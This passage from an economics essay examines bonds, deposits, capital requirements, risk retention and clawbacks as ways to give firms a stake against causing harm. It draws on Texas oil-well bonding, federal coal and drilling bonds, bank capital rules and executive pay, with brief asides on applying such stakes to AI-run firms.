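When an oil well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't leak into the groundwater. An operator that goes bankrupt before plugging a well leaves an orphan well, which the state often pays to plug. Many Texas producers had little to lose in a bankruptcy. Between 1996 and early 2002, four-fifths of them had annual revenue below about $1.05 million, and one-fifth had less than $27,000, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*.

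The Texas legislature passed the bonding law in June 2001. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) explains that insurers based the price of a bond partly on a driller's safety history and its ability to cover environmental costs, so a bad record made a bond more expensive.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the rule's gradual introduction in Texas to study its effects. From March 2002, each firm had to post a bond when it next renewed its annual license, in a month the state had assigned to it. For a year, some firms had bonds while otherwise similar firms didn't yet need them, so Boomhower could compare the two groups' output in the same month. For environmental outcomes, he compared Texas before and after the rule, then checked the main results against Louisiana, which had no such change.

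| Outcome | Change after the rule |
|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, among firms leaving the industry | −65% |
| Violations of water protection rules | −25% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per active drilling rig | −69%, or −51% relative to Louisiana |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of firms | about −5% |

Departing firms together orphaned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month after it. The share of departing firms in Texas that left any orphan wells fell by 4.6 percentage points relative to Louisiana, almost the same as the drop in Texas alone.

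The improvement came from small firms, whose water violations fell by a third, while those of large firms hardly changed. We would expect this if small firms had been risking damage they couldn't pay for, because large firms already had assets to lose. A general improvement in drilling practices would probably have shown up at large firms too.

The evidence on blowouts is weaker because Boomhower couldn't reliably match them to firms and had only statewide totals. He also dated the change in blowouts and violations from June 2001, nine months before any firm had to post a bond. Firms may have improved early because they knew that insurers would look at their records, but the timing leaves more room for other causes. Boomhower reviewed the other oil and gas rules that Texas adopted in those two years and found them mostly procedural.

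Plugging wells is also an easy case for a bond. The Hamilton Project (2023) points out that regulators can't afford to watch thousands of drilling sites, but a driller that wants its bond back has a reason to take care when nobody is watching. This works as long as somebody inspects the site before returning the bond. An inspector can find an unplugged well years later, so the detection probability (q) is close to one. The probability of detecting that a security audit was superficial would be much lower.

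### Which firms left, and what happened to their wells

Many small firms responded to the rule by leaving the industry. Boomhower estimates what share of each size group left each year, counting years from March to February so that 2002 is the year the rule took effect.

| Size of firm | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
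| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Fewer firms left in 2003 than in 2001, so the rule may have hastened some departures that would have happened anyway.

According to the American Economic Association's summary, the drillers with the worst environmental records also left altogether. The bond gave firms a reason to behave, as the basic condition (S ≥ g/q) describes, but it also removed firms that insurers didn't want to guarantee or that couldn't afford the price. The fall in violations reflects both effects, so it is an unreliable guide to how much a bond would improve the conduct of a firm that stays in business.

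Most of the oil production continued. During the year of the change, 15.6% of the leases held by the smallest 60% of firms passed to another operator, compared with 9.0% in adjacent years. For their most productive leases, the figures were 12.8% and 3.9%. Boomhower finds that most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, but its harms may have outweighed its benefits.

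Wells more often move in the other direction. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of transfers between 1992 and 2023. Low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. These wells produced about as much as similar wells that hadn't changed hands, but their new owners were less likely to plug them. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes one such buyer, Remnant, which took over several hundred aging wells in 2015, filed for bankruptcy within four years and left behind 401 wells across New Mexico. A large company can avoid cleaning up a well by selling it to a company that will never be able to afford the work. A regulator could make this harder by refusing to approve a sale until the buyer has posted a bond large enough to cover plugging the well.

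### Bonds far below the cost of cleanup

A driller that is about to close compares the cost of plugging its wells with the bond it would forfeit by walking away. If plugging a well costs $71,000 and the bond is $10,000, the driller saves $61,000 by walking away, even if the regulator is certain to notice. A bond that small therefore makes a difference only if the driller has something else to lose.

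American regulators have often set bonds this low. The Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land for drilling, held about $425 million in bonds for 110,000 wells in 2023, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026). That was $3,873 per well, about 5% of the $71,000 that the bureau estimated it would cost on average to clean one up. The minimums dated from 1951 and 1960, and the bureau had never adjusted them for inflation. An operator could post the same $25,000 whether it had 10 wells in a state or 100.

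In 2024 the bureau raised the minimums. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a watchdog group that favors the increase, compares the minimums with the cost of cleaning up the wells a typical bond covers.

| What the bond covers | Minimum before 2024 | Minimum under the 2024 rule | Median cleanup cost | Average cleanup cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | $10,000 | $150,000 | $71,000 | $994,000 |
| All of an operator's wells in one state | $25,000 | $500,000 | $497,000 | $4,686,000 |

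The median is far below the average because a few operators have very many wells. Even the higher minimum would therefore cover only a small part of the largest operators' costs, though it would cover the typical operator's. The Bureau of Land Management's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* gives operators with existing leases until June 22, 2027, to raise their statewide bonds to that minimum, a year later than originally planned.

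Operators may never have to meet the higher minimums, because in June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management proposed a return to the old ones in *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), with comments due by August 24. The bureau argues that high bonds tie up capital that firms could use to drill, and that it can demand more from risky operators when it reviews their bonds. Under the review policy it adopted in 2024, the bureau scores operators by risk and requires a bond for the full cleanup cost when more than half of an operator's wells are idle.

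The record of such reviews isn't encouraging. Under the old rules, the bureau could already ask for larger bonds, but 82% stayed at the minimum, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The newer policy may work better, but a low minimum leaves the public unprotected whenever a review is late or lenient. The group estimates that returning to the old levels would expose taxpayers to $6.2 billion in cleanup costs. That figure is a ceiling, because it assumes that operators abandon every well now producing on federal land.

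The states have the same problem. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds fell short of the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of 13 states. According to KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026), New Mexico's land office raised its minimum bond to $150,000 in September 2026. The old minimum was between $10,000 and $25,000 and had not risen in 40 years. Plugging one abandoned well there tends to cost at least $100,000. Industry groups say the office lacks the authority to raise the minimum, and the office has gone to court to establish that it does have it.

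Texas bonds were small too, covering only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Their size makes Boomhower's results more surprising, and suggests that a good part of the improvement came from insurers choosing whom to guarantee. It also helps explain why Texas still has so many orphan wells. IEEFA (2026), a research group critical of the industry, finds that the cost of plugging the backlog has grown by an average of 22% a year since 2016, as orphan wells have become more numerous, deeper and more expensive to plug. A bond fixed in dollars becomes much less effective over such a period.

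### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

In coal mining, regulators can let the financially strongest firms post nothing. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* describes the law of restoring damaged land as a bargain in which a company may profit from the land now if it promises to pay for expensive repairs later. The federal surface mining law of 1977 requires a bond to back this promise, but lets states accept a "self-bond" from a company that passes certain financial tests. A self-bond is the company's own promise to pay, with no third-party guarantee.

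Three of the largest American coal companies then went bankrupt within nine months: Alpha Natural Resources in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. Wyoming held self-bonds of about $411 million from Alpha and $486 million from Arch. In the bankruptcies it settled for priority claims of about $61 million and $75 million, roughly 15% of what the companies had promised.

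Wyoming avoided the worst because the companies reorganized, their large western mines kept operating, and guarantees from third parties replaced the self-bonds. But that depended on the mines still being worth operating. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended that Congress end self-bonding.

A self-bond costs almost nothing because it puts nothing new at stake. The company already owed the cleanup, and its promise to pay is worth least when it goes bankrupt, which is when the state needs the money. The financial tests measured each company's condition while coal was selling well, and a fall in demand then weakened all the companies at once. Requiring an AI-run company only to show a healthy balance sheet would have the same weakness.

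### What it costs to lock up a stake

As with money in escrow, the annual cost of a cash deposit is the return the firm gives up:

S × (k − y),

where k is the firm's cost of capital (the return that its lenders and investors require), and y is the yield on the deposit. For the purchasing firm in the earlier examples, a $40 million stake at a 12% cost of capital and a 4% yield costs $40 million × 0.08, or $3.2 million a year. If each $50 million job ties up the stake for a year, an honest firm has to add 6.4% to its price.

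The same stake costs some firms much more than others. In the table below, the established firm can buy a surety bond without collateral. Investors in the new firm want a 25% return because they might lose everything. The fees are illustrative but fall within the usual range of 1% to 15%.

| Firm | What it posts | Annual cost of a $40 million stake |
|---|---|---|
| Established firm with good credit | Surety bond at 1%, no collateral | $0.4 million |
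| Firm with a 12% cost of capital | Cash earning 4% | $3.2 million |
| New firm with a 25% cost of capital | Cash earning 4% | $8.4 million |
| The same new firm | Surety bond at 3%, fully backed by cash earning 4% | $9.6 million |

If the two firms are otherwise equally efficient, the rule lets the established firm charge up to $8.4 million more per job before the new one can undercut it. Its own bond costs $0.4 million, so it keeps up to $8 million of the increase. A bond requirement therefore protects incumbents from competition at their clients' expense. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, the extra profit also gives incumbents more to lose by cheating. Most AI-run companies would start out like the new firm in this table, with no record and few assets.

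Small drillers complain of this. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the US government, reports that these drillers found the 2024 federal bonds a serious financial barrier and that the surety market didn't help. The complaint is plausible, given which firms left the industry in Texas, but we would expect the same pattern if sureties were correctly turning away firms that would leave their wells unplugged.

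Some rules favor incumbents more directly. An Oklahoma bill described in Southwest Ledger's *Bills propose increase in oil/gas operator surety requirements* would stop new drillers from submitting a financial statement in place of a bond, while existing drillers in good standing could still do so. Legislators may use such exemptions to quiet opposition, but established companies can also go bankrupt.

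A deposit is especially expensive when it is held for a long time. Suppose a driller deposits $100,000 when it drills a well and gets it back after plugging the well thirty years later. At the same rates of 12% and 4%, it gives up $8,000 a year, which has a present value of about $64,000. If plugging the well costs $100,000 in thirty years, the present value of that cost to the driller is only about $3,300. Drillers understandably object to the deposit, but a driller that values a distant cleanup at $3,300 will also do little now to prepare for it.

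### Good firms that a rule keeps out

The minimum-asset rules that Shavell analyzed in 2005 can keep out worthwhile firms because they exclude any firm with too few assets, whether or not its activity does more harm than good.

Suppose an activity carries a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $100 million of harm, so the average harm is $1 million a year. Three firms are considering it.

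| Firm | Yearly profit before paying for accidents | Assets | Average yearly loss from liability | Does it operate without a rule? | Should it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 million | $30 million | $0.3 million | Yes | Yes |
| B | $0.5 million | $30 million | $0.3 million | Yes | No |
| C | $0.5 million | $60 million | $0.6 million | No | No |

Firm C stays out even without a rule because it has enough to lose. A rule requiring $50 million in assets would stop both firm B and firm A. Stopping B saves society $0.5 million a year on average, but stopping A costs society $2 million a year, so the rule is worthwhile only if there are more than four firms like B for every firm like A. *Minimum Asset Requirements* (Shavell 2002) concludes that the best minimum generally balances these two effects, so it may well be lower than the full harm.

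Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reach a harsher result by assuming that a firm can only make an accident less severe, not less likely as in Shavell's model. A firm with $30 million then has no reason to reduce the harm from $100 million to $50 million, since it loses everything either way. Kim and Koh show that it can be best to ban everyone who couldn't pay in full.

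In Texas, the loss of worthwhile activity was probably small, because a driller that couldn't get a bond could sell its good wells to one that could. The loss would be larger if firm A's value lay in an idea or a team that no other firm could take over.

### Bonding against unknown harm

Oil regulators know roughly what it costs to plug a well. But *A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) argues for bonds even when nobody knows how much harm an activity will do. A firm would deposit an amount equal to the best current estimate of the worst damage it might cause. The money would earn interest, and the firm would get it back as it showed that the worst had not happened or could not happen.

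Ordinary liability requires victims to prove harm after it occurs, whereas this scheme makes the firm pay for uncertainty about harm until the firm resolves it. Suppose the worst case is $100 million, and research could show that it is only $40 million. The firm would recover $60 million and, at the same rates of 12% and 4%, save $4.8 million a year, so it has a strong reason to do the research. It also has a reason to produce research that understates the danger, so somebody independent would have to judge the results.

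Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy are more doubtful in *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (1993). They point to moral hazard, including the danger that whoever holds a bond will find a pretext to keep it. They also point to firms' lack of ready cash and to legal restrictions on contracts, the same problem employers face when a court treats a large bond as a penalty. They expect bonds to work best when people understand the possible damage well, can observe what the firm does, and can say when its obligation ends.

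Well plugging meets most of these conditions, but the activities that concern Costanza and Perrings mostly don't, because the damage is uncertain and may appear long after the firm gets its deposit back. The deposit may also be too large for anyone to post. A company whose worst case was $10 billion would pay $800 million a year to keep that sum on deposit, and most would give up the activity. Costanza and Perrings might accept this for a dangerous activity, but if the worst-case estimate reflects ignorance, the deposit would also stop safe ones. Their scheme seems most useful for harms that are uncertain but bounded, and that research can clarify within a few years.

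### Ways to make stakes cheaper

The simplest remedy is to pay interest on the deposit. Interest reduces the annual cost of the purchasing firm's $40 million deposit from $4.8 million to $3.2 million. But safe deposits will never pay the 25% that a new firm's investors want, so interest offsets a smaller share of the cost for new firms, whose costs are highest.

A surety bond lets a firm avoid tying up its own cash, but only if a surety is willing to trust it. It also gives a private company the job of deciding who may operate. In Texas this seems to have worked well, because insurers charged according to risk. But Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements And Compulsory Liability Insurances*, finds that when insurers can't see how careful a firm is, required insurance weakens the firm's incentive to take care and may be worse than a minimum-asset rule. A surety's right to repayment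 reduces this problem, as long as the firm has assets left to repay it.

#### Scaling the bond to the risk

Regulators can also lower the total cost by requiring smaller bonds where the risk is lower. Ho's analysis of orphan wells in Kansas suggests setting bonds by factors that affect plugging costs, such as depth, location and distance from groundwater. Utah now ties bonds to a company's production and the number of its wells at risk of being orphaned, according to EDF's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). Low-risk operators can keep paying lower rates. A flat bond requires as much from a careful operator with three shallow wells as from an operator with three hundred deep ones. These rules correct that, but they are too new to have shown results.

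Scaling a bond to exposure works only if the regulator updates the bond as the exposure grows. Wells are easy to count, but an AI-run firm that takes on a thousand clients in a day could outgrow its bond before anyone recalculates it. The rule might therefore need to limit the firm's business to what its existing bond can support.

#### Discounts for a clean record

New Mexico's new rule lets the land office raise the bond of a company that has failed to deal with spills or other violations. A regulator could also lower the bond of a company that has behaved well. This would reward good conduct and reduce the barrier to entry over time, though new firms would still start with the largest bonds.

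A discount on the bond is safe only if the firm would lose something else of equal value if caught. If the purchasing firm's bond falls from $40 million to $10 million after five clean years, the firm must have $30 million in future profits at stake. Otherwise it has a reason to behave for five years and then cheat. A clean record is also weak evidence of good conduct when detection is rare. With a 1% chance of discovery per year, a firm that cheats constantly has a 95% chance of a clean record after five years.

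#### Pooled funds

Every firm in an industry pays a fee into a pooled fund, which pays for damage that failed firms leave behind. Texas has such a fund for oil wells. TIPRO (2023), a trade association of Texas producers, says that industry fees and taxes supply most of the money and that bonds are one of more than 20 sources.

A pool costs each member much less than a full bond, because only a few members fail in any year, but it also weakens each member's own stake. Suppose 100 firms share the costs equally and one abandons a well that costs $100,000 to plug. That firm pays $1,000 if it stays in business and nothing if it has gone bankrupt, whereas it would have lost $100,000 if it had posted its own full bond.

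Charging riskier members higher fees restores some of the incentive, if the fund can identify them. Members might also watch each other, but a firm in a pool of 100 gets only 1% of the saving from reporting a careless member. A safer arrangement draws on each firm's own bond first and uses the pool only for what remains. The bond then has to be large enough to deter the firm by itself, and the pool protects the public if the bond proves too small.

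## Capital requirements, risk retention and clawbacks

A pooled fund spreads each loss across an industry, so the firm that caused it pays very little. Financial regulators often make whoever takes a risk bear part of the loss instead. Capital requirements put the loss on a bank's owners. Risk retention makes a firm that creates and sells a risk keep part of it, and clawbacks take back pay that an executive has already received.

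| Rule | Who loses | What they lose | When | Where the loss goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital requirement | The owners | The money they have invested in the bank | As soon as loans go bad | It spares depositors and other lenders |
| Risk retention | Whoever packaged the loans, or a buyer who takes its place | The value of the slice it kept | When borrowers default | It spares other investors, if the slice takes the first losses |
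| Clawback | An executive | Pay based on wrong figures | After the company corrects its accounts | To the company, and so to its shareholders |

### Owners' equity

A bank's capital is mainly its owners' equity, which is what the owners would have left if the bank sold all its assets and repaid all its debts. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million, using $92 million from depositors and other lenders and $8 million from its owners.

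| | At the start | After losing $5 million | After losing $12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the loans | $100 million | $95 million | $88 million |
| Owed to depositors and lenders | $92 million | $92 million | $92 million |
| Owners' equity | $8 million | $3 million | Nothing |
| Loss to depositors, lenders or a deposit insurer | None | None | $4 million |

The bank has lent out the $8 million, so it costs the owners less than locking the same amount in escrow would. But the bank can lose the money before anyone makes a claim on it.

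Equity also changes which risks the owners want to take. Suppose the bank can make safe loans that earn $1 million, or bet on property, with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $15 million. The bet loses $2.5 million on average. But owners with only $4 million of equity can't lose more than that, so they gain an average of 0.5 × $10 million − 0.5 × $4 million, or $3 million, and prefer the bet. With $12 million of equity they would lose an average of $1 million, so they prefer the safe loans. They are indifferent at $8 million. This is the judgment-proof problem again, and a capital requirement reduces it by giving the owners more to lose.

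The calculation changes if a manager makes the choice. Suppose she gets a bonus of 2% of any profit and nothing if the bank makes a loss. The safe loans bring her $20,000, while the bet brings her $200,000 half the time, an average of $100,000. She prefers the bet whether the owners have $4 million or $40 million at stake. More equity deters her only if the owners notice what she is doing and can stop her, or if her own pay falls when they lose.

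#### Evidence from banks

Allen Berger and Christa Bouwman found in *How Does Capital Affect Bank Performance During Financial Crises?* (2013) that capital improved small banks' chances of survival at all times and larger banks' chances mainly during banking crises. That could be because banks with more capital took fewer risks, or simply because they could absorb larger losses.

In *Bank Governance, Regulation and Risk Taking* (2009), Luc Laeven and Ross Levine compared banks across many countries and found that those with more powerful shareholders took more risk. We would expect this if owners with limited liability like risk more than salaried managers do. They also found that capital rules could increase or reduce risk-taking, depending on who owned the bank.

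Paying managers in shares doesn't solve the problem either. René Stulz and Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), found no evidence that banks whose chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders did better in the 2008 crisis, and some did worse. The chief executives didn't sell their shares in anticipation of the crisis, and they lost a great deal of money. Many of them presumably didn't see the losses coming, and a stake can't deter managers from taking a risk they don't believe exists.

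#### The Basel rules in 2026

The Basel rules are international standards for bank capital. The European Union has applied most of the latest package since January 2025, and the United Kingdom planned to follow in January 2027. The United States was still finishing its version in December 2026. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress she expected final rules before the end of the year. The March proposal would lower the largest banks' requirements by about 5%, whereas the original 2023 plan would have raised them by as much as 20%.

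One dispute concerns credit lines, such as those on credit cards, that a bank can cancel at any time. Banks currently hold no capital against the unused part. The proposal would count 10% of it when setting capital requirements. Banks object that they could cancel the lines if trouble came, and that the change might force them to offer less credit. Regulators doubt that banks would cancel them in a crisis. The size of the stake therefore depends partly on which promises a regulator counts. Regulators would also have to decide which promises to count for an AI-run firm that can commit itself to many clients quickly.

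The largest American banks also have to hold enough capital to survive a hypothetical recession that the Fed designs each year. On September 30 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized changes to this stress test. It will invite public comment each year on the scenarios and any material changes to the models. From 2028 it will average each bank's two most recent results. The Fed expects this averaging to halve the yearly swings in banks' requirements without much changing the total, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Fed governor Michael Barr voted against the changes because he thought they would significantly weaken the test. Publishing more about the test makes it fairer, but may help banks prepare for the test instead of for a recession.

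Such rules attract heavy lobbying because a small change in the percentage is worth a lot to the banks. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has sued over the proposal, accusing Bowman of meeting secretly with the heads of large banks to manipulate it. The Fed has asked the court to dismiss the suit as premature because the rules aren't final (Perera 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

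### Keeping part of a risk that one sells

A bank loses money when loans it has kept go bad, but it may not care what happens to loans it has sold. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many lenders sold their mortgages to sponsors, firms that pooled the loans and sold investors securities backed by the borrowers' payments. This is called securitization. The Richmond Fed describes one account of the crisis in which sellers could deceive investors because the pools were complicated and investors knew little about how carefully anyone had checked the borrowers.

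The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the sponsor of a securitization to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. The Philadelphia Fed explains that this is supposed to encourage the sponsor to check the loans, and to show investors that the sponsor will also lose money if the loans fail. The sponsor may not hedge the retained risk or pass it to anyone else.

#### Vertical and horizontal slices

Securitized pools usually divide losses by rank. Holders of the lowest-ranked securities lose money first, and holders of the safest lose money only when everyone below them has lost everything. A sponsor can keep a vertical slice, which is 5% of every rank, or a horizontal slice, which is the lowest-ranked 5% by market value. It can also combine the two, for example by keeping 3% vertically and 2% horizontally (Furfine, *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*,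 2018).

Suppose the pool is worth $100 million and, for simplicity, every security sells at face value.

| Losses on the pool | Sponsor's loss with a vertical slice | Sponsor's loss with a horizontal slice |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $0.1 million | $2 million |
| $5 million | $0.25 million | $5 million |
| $20 million | $1 million | $5 million |

Suppose the sponsor could save $500,000 by skipping checks that would have prevented $2 million of losses. With a vertical slice, it would bear only $100,000 of those losses, so it would skip the checks. With a horizontal slice, it would bear the whole $2 million as long as total losses stayed below $5 million, so it would do the checks. Once losses pass $5 million, the holder of a horizontal slice has nothing more to lose, while the holder of a vertical slice still loses five cents of every additional dollar lost.

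For commercial mortgages (loans on property such as offices, shops and apartment buildings), the sponsor can sell the horizontal slice to a specialist investor instead of keeping it. The specialist must examine every loan and hold the slice for at least five years. Examining every loan is realistic because these pools typically contain only 40 to 250 loans. A Federal Reserve paper reports that rating agencies and first-loss investors re-examine most of them.

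#### What the rule leaves out

A sponsor doesn't have to keep any of the risk when every loan in the pool is a "qualified residential mortgage", meaning that it meets a safety standard. Pools guaranteed by the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are also exempt, since the guarantor already bears the risk. That exemption covers about 60% of the commercial mortgage market by value. A further exemption for especially safe commercial loans would cover only about 4% of commercial loans outside the guaranteed pools.

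Open-market CLOs are funds that buy companies' debts from third parties and sell securities backed by them. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that the managers of these funds aren't securitizers under the act, as PolicyRisk summarizes. The court reasoned that a manager who never owned the loans can't transfer them or "retain" part of them. This reading of the statute makes sense, but it exempts the people who choose which loans the fund buys from risk retention. They may still have something to lose if their fees depend on how the loans perform.

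#### Does retention make loans safer?

Before the rule, sponsors who kept more risk sold better loans. In *Design of Financial Securities*, Begley and Purnanandam (2016) studied pools of home loans from the years before the crisis. Among loans that looked equally good on paper, borrowers were less likely to fall behind when the pool had a larger bottom slice. The difference was greatest where sponsors probably knew much more than buyers. Investors also paid more for the other securities from pools with a larger bottom slice.

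This doesn't show that forcing a careless sponsor to keep a slice would make it careful. A sponsor with good loans may keep more of them because it knows they are good. A legal minimum can even make retention less informative, since investors can no longer learn much from a sponsor keeping 5% when the law requires it.

Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani (2019), in *Does skin-in-the-game affect security performance?*, come closer to measuring the effect of the stake itself. They studied first-loss investors in commercial mortgages who sold their slices to collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), funds that bought such slices and sold claims on them. Other investors couldn't see these sales. When first-loss investors kept less, the higher-ranked securities were significantly more likely to default. Sales to affiliated CDOs within a year of the original deal accounted for the whole effect.

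To test whether investors had simply sold the slices they already knew were bad, Ashcraft and colleagues used differences in first-loss investors' access to CDO funding. Better access gave investors a reason to sell that didn't depend on the quality of a particular pool, and the result held. The study is therefore good evidence that a stake matters, and that it stops working if its holder can sell it unseen. The later ban on hedging and the five-year holding period address this problem.

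The 5% rule took effect for commercial mortgages on December 24, 2016. Furfine compared 12,836 loans in pools that the rule covered with 49,319 in pools guaranteed by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or similar bodies, before and after that date. The pools dated from January 2014 to March 2018.

| Outcome | Change for loans under the rule, relative to exempt loans |
|---|---|
| Interest rate | +0.47 percentage points |
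| Loan as a share of the property's value | −3.6 percentage points |
| Property's income as a percentage of its debt payments | +26 percentage points |
| Share of loans with signs of trouble by June 2018 | −4.8 percentage points |

Lenders seem to have become more careful, and they passed the cost on to borrowers, who would pay about $47,000 more in interest a year on a $10 million loan. Furfine reached the same conclusions in the version published in 2020.

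The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Average interest rates rose by only 0.15 percentage points in a simple comparison, but the estimate grows to 0.47 as Furfine adjusts for differences between loans and for lenders' uncertainty about which loans the rule would cover. The exempt loans were almost all for apartment buildings and health care, while the others also covered hotels, offices and shops, but the results are similar for apartment loans alone. The finding about trouble is the weakest, because only 4.6% of all the loans showed any sign of it, about four-fifths of those borrowers were still paying on time, and the loans made under the rule had been in their pools for at most about 18 months.

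Furfine also found that first-loss investors held an average of 10.3% of a pool's face value under the rule, up from 3.4% between 2004 and 2007. The share was that high because these risky securities sell for about half their face value. Lenders hurried to sell loans before the deadline, cutting the typical time to sale from 3.5 months to just over two. Before the crisis, sponsors of riskier pools had kept larger bottom slices, but under the rule nearly all sponsors kept between 10.0% and 10.6%.

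The form of the retained slice may still give investors information. Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi (2019), in *Risk Retention and Information in the Face of Regulation*, find that investors accepted lower returns on pools where the retained part was purely first-loss. In Furfine's sample, though, sponsors used the horizontal (first-loss) form about as often as the vertical one, with 24 horizontal, 23 vertical and 16 mixed pools.

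Retention can also affect what lenders do after a borrower falls behind. *The Impact of Skin in the Game on Bank Behavior* finds that banks that kept a share of European home loans recovered 11 percentage points more of the money on loans that defaulted. Borrowers who fell behind also spent 12 fewer months in arrears. Together with fewer defaults, this saved about €112 per loan per year.

#### Large slices with new problems

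The stake can also give a sponsor reason to make a fund's results look better. *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?* (2025) studies funds backed by commercial property loans whose sponsors keep all the riskiest securities, far more than 5%. When a loan gets into trouble, the sponsor often buys it back at full price. This protects investors, but it moves the loss to the sponsor's balance sheet and keeps it out of the fund's record of returns. If many loans failed at once, the sponsor might be unable to keep buying them.

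These funds also have tests that redirect cash from the sponsor's slice to investors in safer slices when too many loans look bad. Sponsors that also manage the troubled loans handle them in ways that make the fund less likely to fail these tests. An outside manager with no slice would have less reason to do this, so the party with the most at stake shouldn't also decide whether its stake has taken a loss.

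Furfine cites a more basic objection from the economist Paul Willen, that financial firms already had too much exposure to property when the crisis began. If so, a rule making them keep more of it would have left them weaker. Retention works best when sellers could identify bad loans by checking more carefully, and does little when sellers and buyers share the same mistaken belief about house prices.

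### Taking back an executive's pay

Clawbacks put the loss on the person who made the decision. If an executive's bonus is 10% of reported profit and she overstates profit by $20 million, she receives an extra $2 million, while the owners later bear the fall in the share price.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 lets the American securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recover bonuses from a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer when misconduct has forced the company to correct its accounts. According to Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption*, the SEC rarely uses this power, probably because it has limited resources and misconduct is hard to prove.

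The Dodd-Frank Act shifted responsibility for clawbacks to company boards. The SEC took until 2022 to write the rule, Rule 10D-1, and companies on American stock exchanges have had to comply since December 2023. If a company corrects a material accounting error, it has to recover the excess incentive pay that its executives received over the previous three financial years. Nobody has to prove misconduct, and the company can't compensate the executives for what they repay. Many corrections still lead to no recovery, for example when the bonus didn't depend on the incorrect figure.

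Removing the need to prove misconduct makes detection more likely, but the stake is small because the executive in the example repays only the $2 million she shouldn't have received. Like confiscating a firm's gain, this alone won't deter her unless discovery is certain. Any further deterrence has to come from the risk of losing her job, her reputation or, in serious cases, her freedom. One SEC commissioner objected, by contrast, that the law would take money from executives who had done nothing wrong.

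#### Bonuses that bankers have not yet received

Withholding unpaid money is easier than recovering money someone has spent. British rules require banks to defer at least 40% of a senior banker's bonus, and banks can reduce the deferred part if misconduct or bad losses come to light. Banks must also be able to claw back bonuses already paid. In October 2025 the regulators roughly halved the deferral period for the most senior bankers, to four years, and let banks start paying the deferred part after one year instead of three.

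The payment schedule can make a large difference to the stake. Suppose a bank defers $600,000 of a banker's bonus every year. If it pays each deferred amount in five equal parts from the third year to the seventh, $3 million of her bonuses is still unpaid just after each award. If it pays in four equal parts from the first year to the fourth, only $1.5 million is. On the shorter schedule, if a loan goes bad in its sixth year, the bank will also have already paid out the whole deferred bonus for the year she made it.

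The United Kingdom abolished its limit on bankers' bonuses in 2023. Regulators argued that the limit had led banks to pay higher salaries, which they can't take back. A bigger bonus puts more of a banker's pay at risk, but it also increases what she can gain by taking chances with the bank's money.

#### Manipulation that a clawback does not reach

Many American companies introduced clawbacks before the law required them to. Among the roughly 3,000 large companies Chan and colleagues examined, excluding financial firms, the number with clawbacks rose from 19 in 2005 to 444 in 2009. Earlier research had found that companies made fewer corrections to their accounts after adopting clawbacks. But managers who will lose pay if the company corrects its accounts also have a reason not to correct them, and auditors appear to have done less checking at these companies. Fewer corrections could therefore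 mean that the companies made fewer errors or that fewer errors were discovered.

Chan and colleagues asked whether managers had found other ways to raise profits. A manager can raise this year's profit through accounting estimates, for example by setting aside too little for warranty claims. If auditors object, the company may have to correct its accounts, which triggers the clawback. She can also cut research or advertising, or offer discounts to bring sales forward. These decisions may damage the business, but the accounts are accurate, so the clawback doesn't apply.

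One study compared changes at 236 companies that adopted clawbacks with changes at 236 similar companies that didn't. Where accounting estimates had raised profits, the adopters reduced the effect by 2.0% of assets relative to the others. But their use of spending cuts and price discounts to raise profits grew by 3.8% of assets. Total manipulation seems to have risen slightly, by 2.6% of assets. That increase is only marginally significant and weakens further after adjusting for how the companies paid their executives, so the safest conclusion is that total manipulation didn't fall.

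The shift was concentrated in fast-growing companies and in those whose investors traded often, where missing a profit target is especially damaging. At companies that made more of these cuts, profits and share returns rose at first but fell back within three years. Companies chose whether to adopt clawbacks, and matching can't account for differences missing from the data, such as a new board that wanted both clawbacks and lower spending. Still, we would expect this pattern when a rule makes one way of reaching a target riskier but leaves the target in place.

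### When the manager is an AI system

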